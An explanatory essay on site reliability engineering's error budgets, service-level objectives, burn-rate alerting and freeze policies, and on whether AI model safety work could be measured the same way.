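# Error budgets and service-level objectives as a way of making reliability work visible, and whether AI safety work could use them

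## Why prevention goes unseen, and what site reliability engineering is

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the practice of having software engineers run production services, the live systems that customers depend on, with measured targets and a cap on manual work. Google began it in 2003. SRE teams quantify failure prevention by setting a target for how well a service should work, a permitted amount of failure, and a rule for what happens when failures exceed that amount. This interests people who work on the safety of AI models because their best results are also the failures they prevent.

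Prevention is hard to see because, when it works, nothing happens. Colleagues can try a newly launched product and managers can count its users, but a team that prevents an outage has nothing comparable to show. Even the team may not know whether the outage would have happened without its work. An organisation that rewards visible work will therefore tend to reward launches and emergency repairs, and to neglect prevention.

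### The capability trap

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) takes its title from a remark by an engineer at a car company. Repenning and Sterman, management scholars at MIT, had spent a decade studying why firms get so little from the improvement programmes they buy, and had done more than a dozen in-depth case studies in industries from semiconductors to oil.

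In their model, output depends on how long people work and on the capability of the process they use. A manager facing a shortfall can press people to work harder or have them improve the process, say by servicing machines or removing the cause of a defect. Working twenty per cent more hours may raise output by twenty per cent while the overtime lasts. An improvement raises the yield of every later hour, but it takes months in a simple process and can take years in a complex one such as product development, and some attempts fail.

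People have limited time, so under enough pressure they take it from improvement work. A supervisor puts off maintenance. An engineer finishes a design on time by not documenting it, and the firm's planned library of reusable designs stays empty. Capability does not drop as soon as someone cancels maintenance, so output rises for a while and the shortcut seems harmless. Then machines begin to break, the shortfall returns larger than before, and managers press harder, which leaves even less time for maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. Getting out of it lowers output at first, because someone has to take working machines off the line, and output recovers only later.

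Managers in the trap also come to overestimate how well pressure works. Suppose a manager needs six more hours of productive effort per worker per week and turns up the pressure. Workers get two of those hours by cutting breaks and idle time, and the other four by skipping training and improvement work. The manager sees the six extra hours, concludes that people had been slacking, and overestimates the effect of pressure by a factor of three. Capability suffers months or years later, when few people will connect the decline to the earlier pressure.

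The pattern becomes entrenched because firms that depend on rescues promote the people who perform them, and those people then favour others like themselves. One project leader told Repenning and Sterman that he or she had got ahead by delivering programmes under duress.

In two of the cases, prevention became visible. In 1991 the chemicals company Du Pont found that it spent 10 to 30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, and got 10 to 15% less uptime. A team there built a simulation game that let staff experience the initial fall and the later rise in a few hours, and some 1,200 people had played it by the end of 1992. At plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, while at 23 comparable plants without it, they rose by 7%. The adopters may have differed from the rest in other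 ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the programme. But the mechanics could now show a record of pump failures and a cost per plant, and compare their own plant with others.

British Petroleum's refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the same method in 1994. Maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months, as managers had learned to expect from the game. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. One team there spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop butane from being burned off, which saved $1.5 million a year. The team's members had known about the problem and how to solve it for eight years.

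A member of the Du Pont team predicted that once the problems went down, managers would take people away and the problems would go back up. Company-wide cuts then weakened the programme and limited its spread, despite savings that Repenning and Sterman conservatively estimated at more than $350 million a year.

### How Google designed an operations team

Software companies had their own conflict between output and upkeep, split between the developers who wrote the product and the systems administrators, or operators, who ran it and responded when it broke. In the *Introduction* to Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*, Ben Treynor Sloss, who founded SRE at Google, writes that developers wanted to launch features and see people use them, while operators wanted nothing to break on their watch. Google estimates that changes to a live system cause roughly 70% of outages, so the launches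 that developers counted as success were also the most likely source of trouble for operators.

Operators defended themselves by requiring checks before a release. A launch review might include a check for every problem that had ever caused an outage. Developers learned to have fewer "launches" and more "flag flips", which switch on code that is already in place, and to divide products up so that fewer features needed review. Such reviews make prevention visible, but mostly as an obstacle to developers.

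The conflict deepened because companies judged the two groups differently. Managers evaluate developers largely on speed and reliability engineers on the stability of the service, according to Google's *Embracing Risk*, a later chapter of the same book. Each group also knew things the other didn't. Developers could see how much time and effort had gone into a release, and reliability engineers could see how the live service was behaving. When they argued over how long to test, or how few users should get a new version first, the outcome could depend on who negotiated better. Prevention also took engineers' time away from building features, a loss that users never saw.

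Treynor Sloss joined Google in 2003 and took charge of a "Production Team" of seven engineers. He had only ever worked in software engineering, and he designed the group to work the way he would want if he were one of its engineers. Half the recruits or slightly more came through Google's ordinary hiring process for software engineers. The rest fell just short of that standard but had rarer skills, most often in networking or the internals of the Unix operating system. He wanted people who would quickly get bored doing tasks by hand and could write programs to do them instead. He also wanted them to have the same standing as developers, and Google compared the two groups' promotion rates to check.

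He also required the owners of a product to set a target for its reliability in advance. Developers could launch what they liked while the service stayed above the target, but launches stopped when it fell below. Treynor Sloss told Murphy, a Google colleague, in the interview *In Conversation* that his engineers measure reliability and enforce the target but do not judge the launches themselves. They usually could not tell how risky a feature was or how well its developers had tested it, and they no longer had to guess.

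### The basic terms

A service-level indicator (SLI) is a measure of how well a service is working, such as the share of requests that succeed. A service-level objective (SLO) is the internal target for an indicator over a stated period. Google's *Service Level Objectives* gives the example of a search service that should answer in less than 100 milliseconds on average.

People often confuse an SLO with a service-level agreement (SLA), a contract with customers that sets a consequence, such as a rebate, for missing a level of service. Google distinguishes the two by asking what happens after a miss. If there is no explicit consequence, the target is almost certainly an SLO. Google Search has no SLA with the public, although an outage still costs the company advertising revenue.

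The error budget is the amount of failure that an SLO permits, or one minus the target. Google called it a "budget" because developers may spend it, ideally on the risks of launching quickly. An outage within the budget is an expected result of changing the product, so nobody has to treat it as a disgrace.

Toil is manual, repetitive work that a machine could do. It leaves a service no better and grows as the service grows. In *Eliminating Toil*, Google sets a goal of keeping toil below half of each reliability engineer's time. The limit protects time to improve the system, the same time that people in the capability trap give up.

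A blameless postmortem is a written analysis of a failure that looks for causes in systems and procedures without punishing individuals. The idea came from healthcare and avionics, according to Google's *Postmortem Culture*, and is based on the reasoning that people who fear punishment will hide problems. Repenning and Sterman found this at one firm, where engineers called the weekly progress review the "liars' club" because everyone in it overstated their progress and hid known defects, hoping someone else's would come to light first.

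These definitions come from the 2016 book. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) is a complete rewrite that includes a chapter on safety engineering, which covers major outages in which no single component failed.

Two decades of measurement have not settled what reliability is worth, a complaint that Niall Murphy, who interviewed Treynor Sloss and co-edited both editions, has made about his own profession. Murphy (2022), in *What SRE Could Be*, describes a "sawtooth" of investment, in which everyone helps during a large outage and the people and money go elsewhere once it ends. He concedes that executives have some reason to behave this way, since world-famous companies have had long series of outages without seeming to lose much.

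He also recalls an engineering leader at a worldwide online brand who told him that the company had no reliability story because its users had no choice but to come back. Another source later told Murphy that people at the company were doing reliability work, whether or not that leader knew about it. An SLO would at least have put the work on a chart, but the leader still would not have known how much to pay for it. Murphy argues that the profession still has no good model for working that out.

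### AI safety work and the two meanings of model risk

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, employ safety engineers whose jobs broadly resemble SRE. Before a release, they run evaluations, which test whether a model will, for example, deceive its users or help someone write malicious software. They also build safeguards by training the model to refuse certain requests and adding classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. After the release, they monitor for misuse and unexpected behaviour. When something goes wrong, they look for the cause, restrict or withdraw the model if necessary, and repair the safeguard.

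People notice incident response because it begins with an incident. The rest of AI safety work is harder to see than the work of keeping a website up. When a server doesn't answer a valid request, it has clearly failed, and software can count the failures. When a classifier blocks a question about a toxin, nobody learns whether the person asking was a poisoner or a pharmacology student. If an evaluation finds nothing, the model may be safe or the test may have been weak. Harm from a model's answer may also occur months later, outside any system the developer can inspect. Managers can easily see the downsides of safety work, such as delayed launches and complaints from customers whose harmless requests the model refused.

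Pumps at Lima failed often enough for a few years of records to show an improvement. Some model failures are at least as common, such as when a user talks the model out of a refusal. Others have never happened, so the count is zero both before and after the safety work, and a manager can't use it to judge the work.

Safety teams could fall into the capability trap too. A team that runs its evaluations by hand for each launch has little time to build better ones. The launches still go out on schedule, so for a while the neglect seems harmless, as it did on the factory floor.

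Model risk here means the chance and size of harm from an AI model's behaviour or use, which is what these engineers try to prevent. In banking, the term means losses from quantitative models that are faulty or used where they should not be, such as one that underestimates how many borrowers will default. Much of that loss falls on the institution that relied on the model. An AI model can also cause harm when its output is correct, as when it gives accurate instructions for breaking into a computer, and the victim may never have used the model. A bank that lets a language model advise its customers has both kinds of risk, and a control for one will not necessarily reduce the other.

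The error budget is based on an observation about online services, that perfect reliability is the wrong target for nearly everything because users can't tell it from something very slightly worse. Treynor Sloss made exceptions for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. AI models don't fit clearly into either group, because the same model drafts emails, where an occasional mistake does little harm, and gets questions from a few people who want to hurt others. Which parts of SRE still work when the failure is harm done by a model?

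## From a reliability target to an error budget

Calculating an error budget is easy, but deciding what counts as a failure and how many failures are acceptable is harder. A team that wanted a budget for model failures would have to make both decisions too.

### Choosing an indicator

*Implementing SLOs*, a chapter of Google's 2018 workbook on site reliability engineering (SRE), recommends dividing the number of good events by the total number of events. A good event might be a request that a website answers successfully, or a stock check at an online shop that used data less than ten minutes old. The ratio always runs from 0%, when no events are good, to 100%, when all of them are, so a team can measure speed, freshness and correctness with the same formula and software.

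The team must also decide where to measure. Suppose it cares about the share of visits in which the home page loads within 100 milliseconds. Server logs are the easiest source, but they omit requests that never reach the server. Automated test visits from outside catch those failures but may miss faults that affect only some users. Code in the page itself comes closest to measuring what users experience, but someone has to build and maintain a system to collect the results. Google advises teams to start with whatever takes the least engineering work and improve it later.

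Then someone has to define success. In the workbook's example of a phone game, the availability indicator counts a response as a failure only if it carries a server error code. A wrong league table sent without an error code would count as a success, so the game needs a separate indicator for correctness. Its engineers run data with known answers through the system and count how often the output is correct, which works as long as the test data resemble the real data.

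### Why the target is below 100%

No team can meet a 100% reliability target for long, because several parts will eventually fail at once, even with backup components. The networks and devices between the service and its users also fail, often more frequently than the service does. Google has measured the background error rate of internet providers at between 0.01% and 1%, and service errors rarer than that can't be distinguished from these background errors.

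A team with a 100% target could also never risk updating its product. Its engineers would have no time to plan improvements, because every failure would breach the target and they would have to deal with it.

How far below 100% to set the reliability target is a product decision. At Google, the product manager usually sets the target, and reliability engineers help turn business goals into numbers. In a small company, the chief technology officer may set it. Whoever owns the target needs the authority to trade new features against reliability. The owner considers what users expect, what competitors provide, whether people pay for the service and whether businesses depend on it.

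Google might promise 99.9% availability per quarter for the office software it sold to companies, and set itself a stricter internal target, because an outage stopped work at every customer. When it acquired YouTube in 2006, it chose a lower target for the site because the users were mostly consumers, the site was changing quickly, and Google thought new features mattered more than availability.

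Google treats the target as a maximum as well as a minimum. A team that aims for 99.99% should do slightly better than that, but not much, because it could have used the extra effort to build features or cut costs. Users also come to expect the reliability they receive. If a service has answered 99.999% of requests for a year, a drop to its official target may annoy people who never knew the target.

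### What another nine is worth

Engineers describe availability in "nines": 99.9% is three nines and 99.99% is four. Google's test for whether to add one compares the extra revenue with the extra cost. Take a service with revenue of $1 million in which every request has equal value. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% means that another 0.09% of requests succeed, which is worth

$1,000,000 × 0.0009 = $900.

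The improvement is worth making if it costs less than $900. By the same calculation, the next nine would bring in only $90. Costs rise with each added nine, and Google warns that one step may cost 100 times as much as the step before.

The test suits Google's advertising systems, where engineers can translate each failed request into lost revenue. Elsewhere it can overestimate the loss, because a customer may try again a minute later and buy the product, or underestimate it, because the customer may leave for good. The test also ignores losses to users that don't appear in the company's accounts.

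Many teams lack the figures to run it. *Why Reliability Is Now a Business Metric* (Vasiliou, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 400 practitioners by Catchpoint, which sells monitoring tools. Only 26% said their teams consistently measure whether better performance affects revenue, the share of visitors who buy, or customer satisfaction. Catchpoint has an interest in finding that teams measure too little, but the result is consistent with Murphy's complaint that the profession has no good model of what reliability is worth.

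A team without revenue figures can start from how the service performs now. Over four weeks, the servers in the workbook's phone game received 3,663,253 requests and answered 97.123% of them successfully, so Google rounds down and proposes a target of 97%. That target would permit about 109,900 failures over the same period, and the 105,388 that occurred would have used 96% of this budget. The target is based on current performance, whether or not players are happy with it, so Google recommends it only as a first draft.

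### Turning the target into a number of failures

The formula for the budget is

error budget = 1 − SLO,

and multiplying it by the total number of events gives the number that may fail. A team can apply this to time or to requests. Measured by time, availability is uptime divided by uptime plus downtime. A year has 525,600 minutes, so a service with a target of 99.99% may be down for 52.56 of them. Measured by requests, availability is the number of successful requests divided by the number of all requests. A service that receives 2.5 million requests a day with the same target may return 250 errors that day.

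Google generally measures reliability by counting requests rather than minutes. Its large services run on machines around the world and are nearly always working for somebody, so it is hard to say whether a given minute was "up" or "down". Counting minutes also gives an outage at three in the morning the same weight as an equally long one at the busiest time of day.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a phone game that receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks and has a target of serving 99.9% of them successfully. Its error budget is the remaining 0.1%, so 1,000 requests may fail.

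Suppose a faulty release makes 10% of requests fail for one hour before someone reverses it. If requests arrive at an even rate, the game gets about 1,488 an hour, so about 149 fail. That uses 15% of the budget and leaves 851 permitted errors. If the servers had gone down completely, the whole budget would have run out in about 40 minutes.

Thurgood's policy covers the preceding four weeks, so the 149 errors stop counting 28 days after they happened. Google also uses fixed quarters. In either case, developers and reliability engineers see the same figure. It comes from the monitoring system, which Google calls a neutral third party, although the people who chose the indicator may have careers to protect.

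### Burn rates and alerts

A team that looked at its budget once a month would learn of a problem too late. The burn rate shows how fast the budget is going:

burn rate = share of requests failing now ÷ (1 − SLO).

At a burn rate of 1, the budget runs out exactly at the end of the period. During the game's faulty release, 10% of requests failed against a permitted 0.1%, which is a burn rate of 100. The share of the budget used is the burn rate times how long it lasted, divided by the length of the period. For the game that is 100 × 1 hour ÷ 672 hours, or 15% again.

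Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, another chapter of the workbook, uses a 30-day period and a 99.9% target. At a burn rate of 2 the budget lasts 15 days, and at 10 it lasts 3 days. A complete outage has a burn rate of 1,000 and uses up the budget in 43 minutes.

Teams use these calculations to decide when to wake an engineer. The obvious rule, sending an alert whenever more than 0.1% of requests have failed over the last ten minutes, would wake engineers too often. Ten minutes at that rate uses only 0.02% of the budget, so a team could get 144 alerts a day, ignore all of them and still meet its target.

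Waiting to alert until a problem has lasted an hour is no better. A complete outage would spend 140% of the budget before anyone was alerted, and an intermittent fault might never trigger the alert. A single burn-rate threshold can also miss serious problems. If the alert fires at a burn rate of 36, a steady rate of 35 uses up the month's budget in 20.5 hours without a warning.

Google therefore recommends several thresholds at once. A fast burn sends a page, a message that interrupts the on-call engineer at any hour, while a slow burn opens a ticket for the next working day.

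| Burn rate | Measured over | Failure rate at a 99.9% target | Share of 30-day budget spent | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1 hour | 1.44% | 2% | Page |
| 6 | 6 hours | 0.6% | 5% | Page |
| 3 | 24 hours | 0.3% | 10% | Ticket |
| 1 | 3 days | 0.1% | 10% | Ticket |

The figure of 14.4 comes from the 720 hours in 30 days. Using 2% of the budget in one hour means using it at 0.02 × 720 = 14.4 times the rate that would use it up in exactly 30 days. Each rule also checks a window one-twelfth as long. For the one-hour rule this is five minutes, so the alert stops about five minutes after the errors end. Without the shorter window, the hourly average would keep the alert going for most of another hour.

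These thresholds don't suit every target. With a target of 90%, even a complete outage has a burn rate of only 10, so the 14.4 alert can never fire. With a target of 99.999%, a complete outage uses up the month's budget in 26 seconds, before many monitoring systems have collected a measurement. No alert can prevent this, so engineers have to design the system to make a complete outage very unlikely. They can, for example, send each new release to 1% of users first, so that a release that fails completely takes 43 minutes to use up the budget.

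### Too few requests

The percentages also become unreliable when a service gets little traffic. A service that receives ten requests an hour gets 7,200 in 30 days, and a 99.9% target allows only seven of them to fail. One failure makes that hour's failure rate 10% and the burn rate 100 (the workbook gives 1,000, apparently by mistake). That failure uses 13.9% of the 30-day budget and triggers a page to an engineer, perhaps because a user's connection dropped for a second.

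Google suggests several remedies, each with a drawback. Engineers can generate artificial requests to get more data, but these cover only some of what users do, and if they succeed while real requests fail, they hide the problem. Grouping several small services together gives a steadier number, but one of them can then fail completely without much effect on the total. A team can also program the app to retry failed requests, so that a single failure matters less, or it can lower the target.

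Google notes that none of this helps when each request is valuable and nobody can retry it. The company may then want to investigate every failure, and an alert arrives after the damage. Some of the harms AI developers worry about most are like this.

### Failures that are not equal

A success ratio gives every request the same weight, but failing to register a new user is worse than failing to check for new email in the background, which the app will soon retry. Google accepts the ratio as a reasonable approximation in many cases, but gives an example where it is misleading. In an app that stores people's contacts, one fault stops some profile pictures from loading, and another shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. The two faults could produce the same number of errors. Google would fix the first promptly and leave the app running, but considers it appropriate to take the whole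 service down for the second.

So even in ordinary web services, some failures should not share an error budget with the others. A team can track them with a separate indicator, or decide in advance to stop the service if even one occurs.

### Averages that hide people

An average can also hide which customers the failures affect. In the example with a million requests over four weeks, one customer might send 1,000 of them. All of that customer's requests could fail and the service could still meet its 99.9% target.

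In *Meaningful Availability* (2020), Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues at Google measured how far the success ratio departs from what users experience. They used records from G Suite, Google's office software, which included Gmail and Drive. In one large group of users, the most active 1% generated 62% of all events, so the success ratio mainly reflected the service this 1% received.

They proposed a measure called user-uptime, which treats each request as a test of the service. After a successful request, they count the service as up for that user until the user's next request. After a failed one, they count it as down. If the user does nothing for longer than a cutoff, which is 30 minutes for Gmail, they count that gap as neither. They then add up the minutes:

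user-uptime = all users' uptime ÷ (all users' uptime + all users' downtime).

Mukherji (2021), a reliability engineer at Pinterest, which built its own version, gives an example in which a user's success ratio is 66.7% but their uptime is 25%. One request succeeds, another fails a minute later, and a third succeeds three minutes after that. Two of the three requests work, but the service is down for three of the four minutes.

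To check user-uptime against the success ratio, Hauer and colleagues simulated an hour in which every request failed for 15 minutes, so true availability was 75%. They ran the simulation thousands of times with 10,000 artificial users. Both measures centred on about 75%, but user-uptime varied much less from run to run. When the users retried failed requests, the success ratio fell below 75% and user-uptime did not.

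The same thing happened in Gmail. One customer with more than 100,000 users had a much worse success ratio than everyone else. A few of its users had connected their mailboxes to an outside app that could not handle large mailboxes and retried without pausing. Those retries lowered the ratio for the whole customer, though even the affected users could still read their email. The ratio can also make an outage look smaller than it is, because people may give up and stop sending requests.

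User-uptime is still an average, so one user in a thousand could have no service at all without changing it much. Google therefore also measures its large customers separately, as they often use the software in their own way. Introducing user-uptime across G Suite took about a year, most of which was spent deciding which operations to count and whether a user could notice when each one failed.

A monthly figure also hides how failures are spread over time. Over a quarter, ten seconds of downtime every hour adds up to the same total as a single six-hour outage. People can usually get past a ten-second failure by trying again, but a six-hour outage takes up most of a working day. Hauer and colleagues therefore find the worst minute, hour, day and so on in the month, and plot the availability of each.

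In one month, Google Drive and Google's messaging service, Hangouts, had the same overall availability, shown as 99.972% in the published graph. Google rescaled its graphs to keep the true values secret, so the figure is useful only for comparison. Most of Hangouts' unavailability came from one four-hour episode. Drive had short failures all month, which would continue until someone found the cause. An error budget would have shown both teams the same amount of budget remaining, although they needed to do different work.

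### What changed in the second edition

Google says its practice has changed since 2016. *SRE book second edition* (Beyer and Huska, 2026) announced the rewritten book on 12 October 2026. According to the Japanese trade publication ITmedia, Google describes the earlier practice as basic availability measures and error budgets that people managed by hand. Teams are now moving towards several layers of objectives based on what users experience, alerts based on burn rate, and software that applies the error budget policy automatically.

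The 2018 workbook already contained burn-rate alerts and a simple form of layering, in which a team requires 90% of requests to finish within 100 milliseconds and 99% within 400, so that fast responses to most requests don't mask slow responses to the rest. Automatic enforcement is the larger change, because previously someone looked at the budget and decided what to do.

Beyer and colleagues begin the new book's chapter on safety engineering with a day in 2019 when people who searched Google Maps for places in Japan mostly couldn't find them. An indicator based on error codes would miss such an outage if the searches returned empty lists, because each empty list would count as a success.

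A poor indicator does more harm when enforcement is automatic. When retries from one outside app lowered the Gmail customer's success ratio, engineers found that only a handful of users had a problem and resolved it with the app's vendor. Software that halted launches whenever the ratio fell too low could have kept every developer on the product from launching because of a few oversized mailboxes.

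## How an exhausted budget stops launches

Software can halt launches automatically only if people have agreed beforehand when launches should stop. They record that agreement in an error budget policy, which sets out what happens once failures exceed the budget and who settles disputes.

### Google's example policy

Thurgood's policy for the phone game covers the game's servers, which get a new release every day, and the apps on players' phones, which get one a week. As long as the game has met its target over the past four weeks, developers release on their normal schedule. If failures exceed the budget, they halt all releases and other changes except security fixes and fixes for "P0" problems, which are so urgent that people drop everything else. The halt lasts until the game is back within its target.

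As written, the halt applies whatever caused the failures, but the cause determines what the developers do in the meantime. They must work on reliability if a bug in their own code or a mistake in their own procedures used up the budget, or if a postmortem shows how the game could keep working when another system it relies on goes down.

The developers may keep building features, but not release them, if the company's network caused the problem, or if another team's service did and that team has already frozen its own releases. The same applies if the errors came from people the target was never meant to cover, such as testers who deliberately overload or attack the game. According to *Embracing Risk*, Google also counts network and data-centre failures against the budget, and the whole team accepts the resulting cut in launches because everyone is responsible for uptime.

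Thurgood also allows for counting mistakes. If the monitoring system missed failures that would have broken the target, developers must work on reliability as if it had caught them. If it counted errors that affected no users, they do not have to. Anyone who disputes the calculation, or what the policy requires, can ask the chief technology officer to decide. The team must also write a postmortem after any single large incident.

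Thurgood describes the halt as permission to work only on reliability when the data show that reliability matters more than new features. He does not intend it as a punishment. Under this policy, a shortfall in reliability restores some of the maintenance time that a shortfall takes away in the capability trap.

### Why stopping changes helps

Halting launches helps because changes set off most of Google's outages. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* breaks down what set off each outage, based on thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017. New versions of programs set off 37%, and changes to configuration, the settings that control a program, set off 31%. Together they account for 68%, close to the 70% that the policy cites. Changes in users' behaviour set off another 9%, and hardware only 2%.

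Suppose the same proportions hold for the phone game and every outage causes about the same number of failed requests. A complete halt would then remove about two-thirds of the failures, and a burn rate of 1.5 would fall to about 0.5. The real effect could be larger or smaller, because Google counted outages, not failed requests. The figures also don't show how risky a single release is, since Google makes very many releases.

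The budget recovers as old failures drop out of the measurement window. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, give the example of a service that is 20 minutes over its 30-day budget. If it lost 15 minutes 29 days ago and five minutes 28 days ago, it will be back in balance in two days, provided nothing else breaks. In practice, they would wait to resume releases until a fifth of the budget was available again, so that a small fault didn't immediately restart the freeze. A single outage that used the whole month's budget in a day would stop releases for a month, which they concede a company may not accept.

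They advise against budgets that reset on the first of each month. Users suffer equally whether a team exhausts such a budget on the first day or on the 28th, but in the first case the team can release nothing for the rest of the month, while in the second it may lose no launches because its next release falls in the new month.

Old failures drop out of the window whether or not anyone has fixed their cause. A release may trigger an outage, but the underlying fault is often a bug or a poor procedure that will still be there when releases resume. Hilton and colleagues therefore want a freeze to last until the team is also confident that the problem won't recur.

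A freeze does even less about failures that aren't caused by a release. For example, a user can find a new way around a safeguard on an AI model that nobody has changed for months. Halting the launch of the next model would leave the current one running and might delay a better safeguard.

### Measuring without judging

Once a service's error budget is gone, reliability engineers at Google stop all its launches until it has made up the lost availability, as Treynor Sloss explained to Murphy. They don't judge individual launches, so they don't try to pick out the safe ones.

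He had not expected developers to push for more testing of one another's features. Many small teams at Google work on different features of the same product and share its error budget. A developer planning a launch next week doesn't want another team's badly tested feature to use up the budget first, so the developer asks the manager over both teams to insist on more testing. Developers are better placed to make that argument than reliability engineers because they know far more about one another's features.

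The shared budget also gives developers a reason to try each feature on a few users first, because they can then attempt more launches. If a service constantly returns errors for no good reason, those errors use up budget that could have gone to new features, so developers and reliability engineers both want to fix them.

This is the founder's own account, and he gave Murphy no figures on how much testing improved. The account is plausible where the teams share a manager who can make one of them wait. Without such a manager, a careless team can use up the budget and leave the others unable to launch.

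### Where the authority comes from

Treynor Sloss considers it crucial to agree on the target beforehand. Reliability engineers can then tell developers that they are only enforcing a target the developers accepted as right for users. He calls this "a physics problem", since arguing cannot raise the measured figure. That figure comes from the monitoring system, so neither side has to trust the other's count.

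Error budgets work only if someone has the authority to stop a launch. In *Embracing Risk*, Google says developers' self-policing depends on that authority. Some disputes at Google went up to the vice president for technical infrastructure and eventually the chief executive. According to Treynor Sloss, they always backed the reliability engineers, and eventually people stopped appealing. He acknowledged that other companies may not give the same support.

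He had another source of leverage because reliability engineers at Google can move freely between teams. He told developers that if they built a system that was miserable to run, he would let its engineers leave, and when too few remained, the developers would have to run it themselves. He said he used this threat "all the time". The threat concerns the burden of running a service more than its error budget, but it gives developers a reason to care about the people who enforce the budget.

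The threat works because developers want the reliability engineers' help. Treynor Sloss estimates that one reliability engineer replaces two developers doing the same work, and for years Google could not hire enough reliability engineers to meet demand. He sent them where they would do the most good and kept them off projects that offered only routine operations. Before a reliability team takes on a service, it also does a production readiness review, which examines how the system behaves and how much work it will create.

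An AI safety team would have less leverage than a reliability team if it threatened to withdraw its support. When reliability engineers leave, developers have to take over on-call duty themselves. Losing the safety team may instead make it easier for developers to launch, unless the company refuses to release a model without an evaluation.

Authority is often missing in ordinary software companies too. In Google's podcast episode *The One With SLOs*, Brian Singer, co-founder of the SLO software company Nobl9, says that teams are very often responsible for SLOs but have no authority over them. For example, a team may be responsible for whether customers can log in to a bank, even though a login passes through 50 or 60 systems that other teams own.

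### How often launches actually stop

Treynor Sloss told Murphy that freezes at Google happen "very rarely". They may be rare because developers police themselves well, as he believes, or because the targets are generous.

*SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020) reports on a survey of 572 professionals by Google and the publisher O'Reilly. A third of respondents worked in technology, only 7% were reliability engineers, and 46% used SLOs. Among the SLO users who answered a question about missed targets, 90% took some action after a miss, and 73% took internal action that disciplined nobody. That action could be anything from a meeting to a full launch freeze, and the survey did not ask how teams used error budgets, so it doesn't show how often an exhausted budget stops launches. For 12% of respondents, the strictest target was 100%, which leaves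 no budget to spend.

Nobl9 sponsored a 2023 survey of more than 300 IT professionals and executives and ran it with the research firm Dimensional Research. According to APMdigest's *SLOs Drive Operational Efficiencies, Visibility and Improved Business Benefits*, 95% said SLOs help them make better business decisions. Respondents could believe this even if their companies had never stopped a launch, and Nobl9 has an interest in the result because it sells SLO software.

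Neither survey names a service whose launches stopped because its budget ran out, nor does Treynor Sloss. The freezes that Hilton and colleagues report from experience at Google are scheduled around events such as Black Friday and New Year. Google's engineers expect unusually many failures in the week after such a freeze, because developers keep writing code during it and the delayed changes all reach users together. A budget freeze would have the same effect if developers kept building features during it, which Thurgood's policy sometimes allows.

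McCoy and Forsgren also describe a budget that changed a decision without a freeze. Evernote, a note-taking app with 225 million users, had a central database that failed badly about every six months, affecting every customer each time. One outage used 600% of the 30-day budget, or a little over two hours of downtime at Evernote's 99.95% target. The engineer in charge of the database had been spending hours restoring it after each failure. He showed the company's leaders the budget reports, and they gave him the engineering time for a redesign. The failure did not recur in the quarter after the redesign was finished.

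The engineer already knew about the problem, as the team at the Lima refinery had known about its butane. The budget gave him a figure that people who had never worked on the database could understand. He could also point to an outage, which an engineer who prevents the first one cannot do.

### GitLab's milder scheme

*Engineering Error Budgets*, in GitLab's public handbook, describes how the code-hosting company uses error budgets without automatically halting launches. Its 99.95% target allows about 20 minutes of failure in 28 days. GitLab assigns each failure to the group that owns the feature, and every group gets the same allowance, regardless of its size or how many features it runs.

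At GitLab, a group that stays within 20 minutes only has to understand where the time went. If it goes over, it must commit to improving reliability, and feature work becomes "secondary". If a group is over budget three months in a row, managers discuss its case and may restrict its feature work further. Every month GitLab circulates a report of how much time each group has used, and it expects groups that went over to comment on it. The report makes poor reliability visible to colleagues even when no launch is stopped.

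A group that asks for an exception may get one if it has planned the repairs but not yet secured the money, or if a major business goal temporarily comes first and the site's reliability isn't directly at risk. A product director and a senior infrastructure manager must both approve, and the handbook then lists the group, the reason and a review date. One group received a target of 99.79%, with a review date of 30 April 2026, so it could focus on long-term work to help the site grow. That target allows about 85 minutes of failure in 28 days, more than four times the usual amount.

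Such exceptions weaken the rule, but anyone can see who approved them and when they are due to end. A manager who ignored an overspent budget would leave no such record.

### Is "ship or stop" too crude?

Alex Hidalgo, a former Google reliability engineer who now works at Nobl9, complains that Google's first SRE book gave readers only one way to use an error budget, which was to ship features while some is left and stop when it runs out. He asks what a team should do if it runs open-source software that other people write, or looks after network hardware. He also doesn't see why a company should halt every feature because a supplier's system collapsed. On Google's podcast, he called the emphasis on this rule one of the biggest mistakes he and his colleagues made in the first two books, although he thinks the rule worked very well for most teams at Google.

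Google's *Embracing Risk* compares halting launches once the error budget is exhausted to "bang/bang" control, in which a device such as a heater is either fully on or fully off. It suggests slowing releases, or reversing recent ones, as the budget runs low.

Hilton and colleagues treat a freeze as a last resort. A team that normally gives 95% of its time to features and 5% to reliability could instead agree to split its time equally until the service meets its target again. It could also pay for spare capacity, if that would prevent the failures, or appoint someone to study the failures and recommend repairs, if managers have promised in advance to prioritize those repairs.

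Hilton and colleagues suggest giving product managers a few "silver bullets" for launches that can't wait, such as one timed for a conference. Each silver bullet overrides a freeze once. Using one counts as a failure, and the team must write a postmortem on why it was necessary. Without these consequences, product managers would have little reason to save them for emergencies.

Tipton and Bramley (2018), in *Applying the Escalation Policy*, test a graded policy based on a document from one of Google's reliability teams.

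| What has happened | What the reliability engineers do |
|---|---|
| An alert shows that the SLO is at risk | Deal with the problem themselves |
| They need help to protect the SLO | Bring in the developers |
| The 30-day budget is gone and nobody has found the cause | Stop releases and ask for more of the developers' time |
| The 90-day budget is gone and nobody has found the cause | Ask executives to assign more engineers |

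In one invented case, another team's faulty release makes half of all requests fail for an hour. With a 99.9% target, this uses about 70% of the 30-day budget, and the service's normal background errors use up the rest. The other team finds the fault and rolls back the release. If the reliability engineers judge a repeat unlikely, releases continue, whereas Thurgood's policy would halt them.

If nobody can explain the outage after a week, the engineers pause feature releases. Finding the cause becomes the top priority for both teams, and the pause lasts until someone finds it or the outage drops out of the 30-day window.

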